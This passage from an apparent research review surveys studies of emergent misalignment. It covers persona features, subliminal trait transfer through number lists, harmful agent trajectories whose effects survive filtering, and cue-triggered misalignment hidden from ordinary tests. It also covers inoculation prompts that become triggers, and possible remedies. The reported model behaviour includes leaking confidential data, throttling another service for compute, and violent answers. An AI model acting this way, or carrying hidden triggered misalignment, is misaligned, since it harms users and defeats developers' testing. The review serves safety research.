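Other groups have found similar structures in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in four such models by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions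 throughout the fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this isn't yet a usable remedy.

These experiments are good evidence that such features help cause the behaviour. They don't show that the model becomes consistently malicious, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it doesn't. The researchers measured how similar the original model's internal activity was for each test question and for the training examples. The closer a question was to the examples, the more harmful the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instructed a model to be evil instead, distance made no difference. The direction associated with misalignment also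 varied with the training data. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found that misaligned models described themselves inconsistently rather than as one new character. When asked "Who are you?" 100 times each, most gave dozens of different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most could also no longer identify their own writing better than chance.

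### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

The persona account explains where a broad change could come from, but not why training usually produces one instead of a model that sabotages code and behaves decently elsewhere. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that this happens because the broad solution is easier for the training procedure to find than the narrow one, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) reports that they also found the broad solution to be more efficient and more stable.

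A model trained on bad medical advice can fit its training data by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving bad advice in general. The narrow solution requires the model to learn more, because it must also keep behaving well on other subjects. All the training questions are medical, so learning to limit the bad advice to medicine does not reduce the loss. The agent that learned to follow its partner, a case of goal misgeneralisation, had a similar gap in its training.

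In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach the narrow solution by changing how fast the model learned at different stages. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the harmful examples equally well but behaved better on other subjects. This fits Soligo's account, although other changes to the training might still succeed.

### Traits that pass through numbers

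In the insecure code, a programmer could at least find the flaw. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which nobody can see it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the steps:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
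2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

The instruction seems to change slightly which numbers the teacher produces. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones based on how often it used each number. For the small models tested, these still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect. A model's parameters affect many outputs at once, so if one adjustment makes both "cat" and certain numbers more likely, a student that learns to favour those numbers may end up favouring cats. The same numbers may have no connection with cats in a model with different parameters,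 which would explain why the effect generally requires teacher and student to have the same origin.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the transfer can also strengthen related traits in the student, sometimes more than the teacher's own trait.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a number called the rank. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, an addition of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A student model that learned a preference for wolves with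 Qwen's standard system prompt in place named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt but only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

Shared origin matters less when the teacher writes ordinary text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between models with different designs through natural language, and suggests that Cloud's attempts at such transfer mostly failed because they used numbers. Text is the more relevant case for developers who train assistants on another model's answers.

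### Agents, images and filtered examples

Developers increasingly train agents on recorded sequences of tool use, which another model often generates. An obvious precaution is to delete harmful steps. Dixit tested this precaution with Llama 3.3 70B and about 1,000 sequences generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some of them, the agent did things like slowing down another service's program to free computing power for its own job. Dixit then measured how often the trained model leaked confidential information in a test scenario built by Anthropic.

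| Examples used for fine-tuning | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless sequences written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless sequences written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful sequences with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful sequences | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful sequences affected the remaining steps too, perhaps through the choice or order of tools. The gap between 24.6% and 15.5% supports this, since neither set contained harmful actions. But the harmless sequences account for more than half of the total increase, which means much of the increase is unrelated to harmful intent. The leaking rates also come from a single scenario, and the same models showed no scheming in other tests.

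Images can make the problem worse, or at least easier to see. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small model that accepts pictures and text, on photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They then tested it on everyday pictures and on general text questions. A judging model scored three answers to each question for misalignment from 0 to 100. The worst score for each question averaged 70.7 with pictures and 41.2 with text alone, compared with about 1 for the original model on pictures. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who tested this model only on text would have underestimated its misalignment.

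Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the examples were harmful. They report the same score and margin of error for another experiment, which used a smaller LoRA adapter and only harmful examples, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

### Ordinary erosion of safety training

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training without causing emergent misalignment. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning, even on harmless examples, can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests they would previously have refused. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a related but distinct failure. A model with weakened safety training might explain how to pick a lock when a burglar asks, whereas an emergently misaligned model might suggest burglary to someone who says they are bored.

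Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that their fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

Researchers usually separate the two effects by comparing each harmful dataset with a harmless one on the same subject. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, count only the difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code. They asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code completed the sentence with ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code completed it with tracking the person down with a gun.

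Dixit found that scores on broad safety tests fell by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, including the one trained on public examples, although the models leaked at very different rates. A developer who looked only at the broad tests would have had no reason to prefer one dataset to another.

### How dependable the effect is

Emergent misalignment is easy to produce in some models and absent in others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. Small models can also become misaligned, as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did when researchers trained it on bad medical or financial advice.

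The format of the training data also affects the misalignment rate. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The misalignment rate was on average 52.5% lower in the code format than in the advice format. The usual test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks, so any reported rate depends partly on how closely the training examples resemble the test.

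Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of harmful behaviour could behave badly in quite different ways.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. On average, their models had done 93% of their learning on the insecure-coding task by the last safe point, before they became broadly misaligned. But Schreiber and Goldstein counted a point as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the control, and that test could miss rare harmful answers. Developers would also need to know that the data is bad in order to stop early.

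Fine-tuning on good examples can reverse the effect, though rapid recovery with a small dataset can be misleading. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code brought its misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misalignment on the test questions. Rao and colleagues saw similarly rapid recovery with 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar. Larger datasets do seem to work. Tagade and colleagues used 2,000 examples of either correct medical advice or general knowledge, and both reduced GPT-4.1's average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08.

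More seriously, the misalignment may still be present but harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the usual questions with a cue from the training data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and training | Usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good answers | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
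| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good answers | near 0% | 0.4% |

Mixing good examples into the training data taught the models when to behave well. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Adding the good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, though it didn't remove the effect completely.

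### Explaining the bad examples

If the educational control works by supplying an innocent reason for the code, developers could supply one for other bad data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example. Without that instruction, the trained model used capitals but still wrote in English.

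Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising to the model. Suppose a model assigns a flawed answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.6 with it. The loss is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.5 with it, so training with the instruction puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

Training on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut the rate of broad misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. An instruction that merely mentioned writing code had no such effect. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes training that favoured playful, brief answers. When the instructions during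 training asked for brevity, the resulting model showed almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

However, the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous personal facts that together matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the same format as the training examples. Inoculation reduced this to almost nothing in most runs, but putting back the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", raised it to nearly 100%. In some runs, even "When roleplaying, be funny!" had a strong effect. Developers who use this method therefore need to test their models with many different system prompts.

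### Training on self-descriptions

Tagade and colleagues tried to strengthen the model's existing character instead. They trained models to identify which of two article summaries they had written, where the other was by Claude. On GPT-4.1, doing this before the harmful fine-tuning was the only preparation that lowered all four measures of misalignment. Training on correct financial or medical advice lowered some measures and raised others. Assigning the labels at random, so that the model learned a confused idea of which writing was its own, made later misalignment worse.

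In another experiment, the researchers mixed the model's descriptions of itself into the harmful data. On GPT-4.1, this reduced misalignment more than either inoculation or the same quantity of ordinary good examples, and combining it with inoculation worked best. The harmful data consisted of odd tastes in art and music, which also cause misalignment for reasons nobody has fully explained, so the result may not carry over to insecure code. However, self-descriptions written by a misaligned model passed its misalignment on to another model.

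### Including the reasons

The same action can have many motives, so another remedy is to include the motive in the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested a limited version of this. They instructed a model to write out its reasoning and then answer trivia questions wrongly, and fine-tuned a second model on the answers, either with or without the reasoning. The instruction stayed in place during training, as in inoculation. Including the reasoning made the second model less likely to misbehave when it later received a similar instruction, but didn't entirely prevent the misbehaviour.

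This probably helps because a wrong answer alone could come from a liar or from someone following instructions, and the reasoning can show which. The reasons in this experiment explained deliberate mistakes, so the result is only indirect evidence about teaching a model why good behaviour is good. A direct test would train two models on the same good answers, one with reasons and one without, and compare them in situations the examples did not cover.
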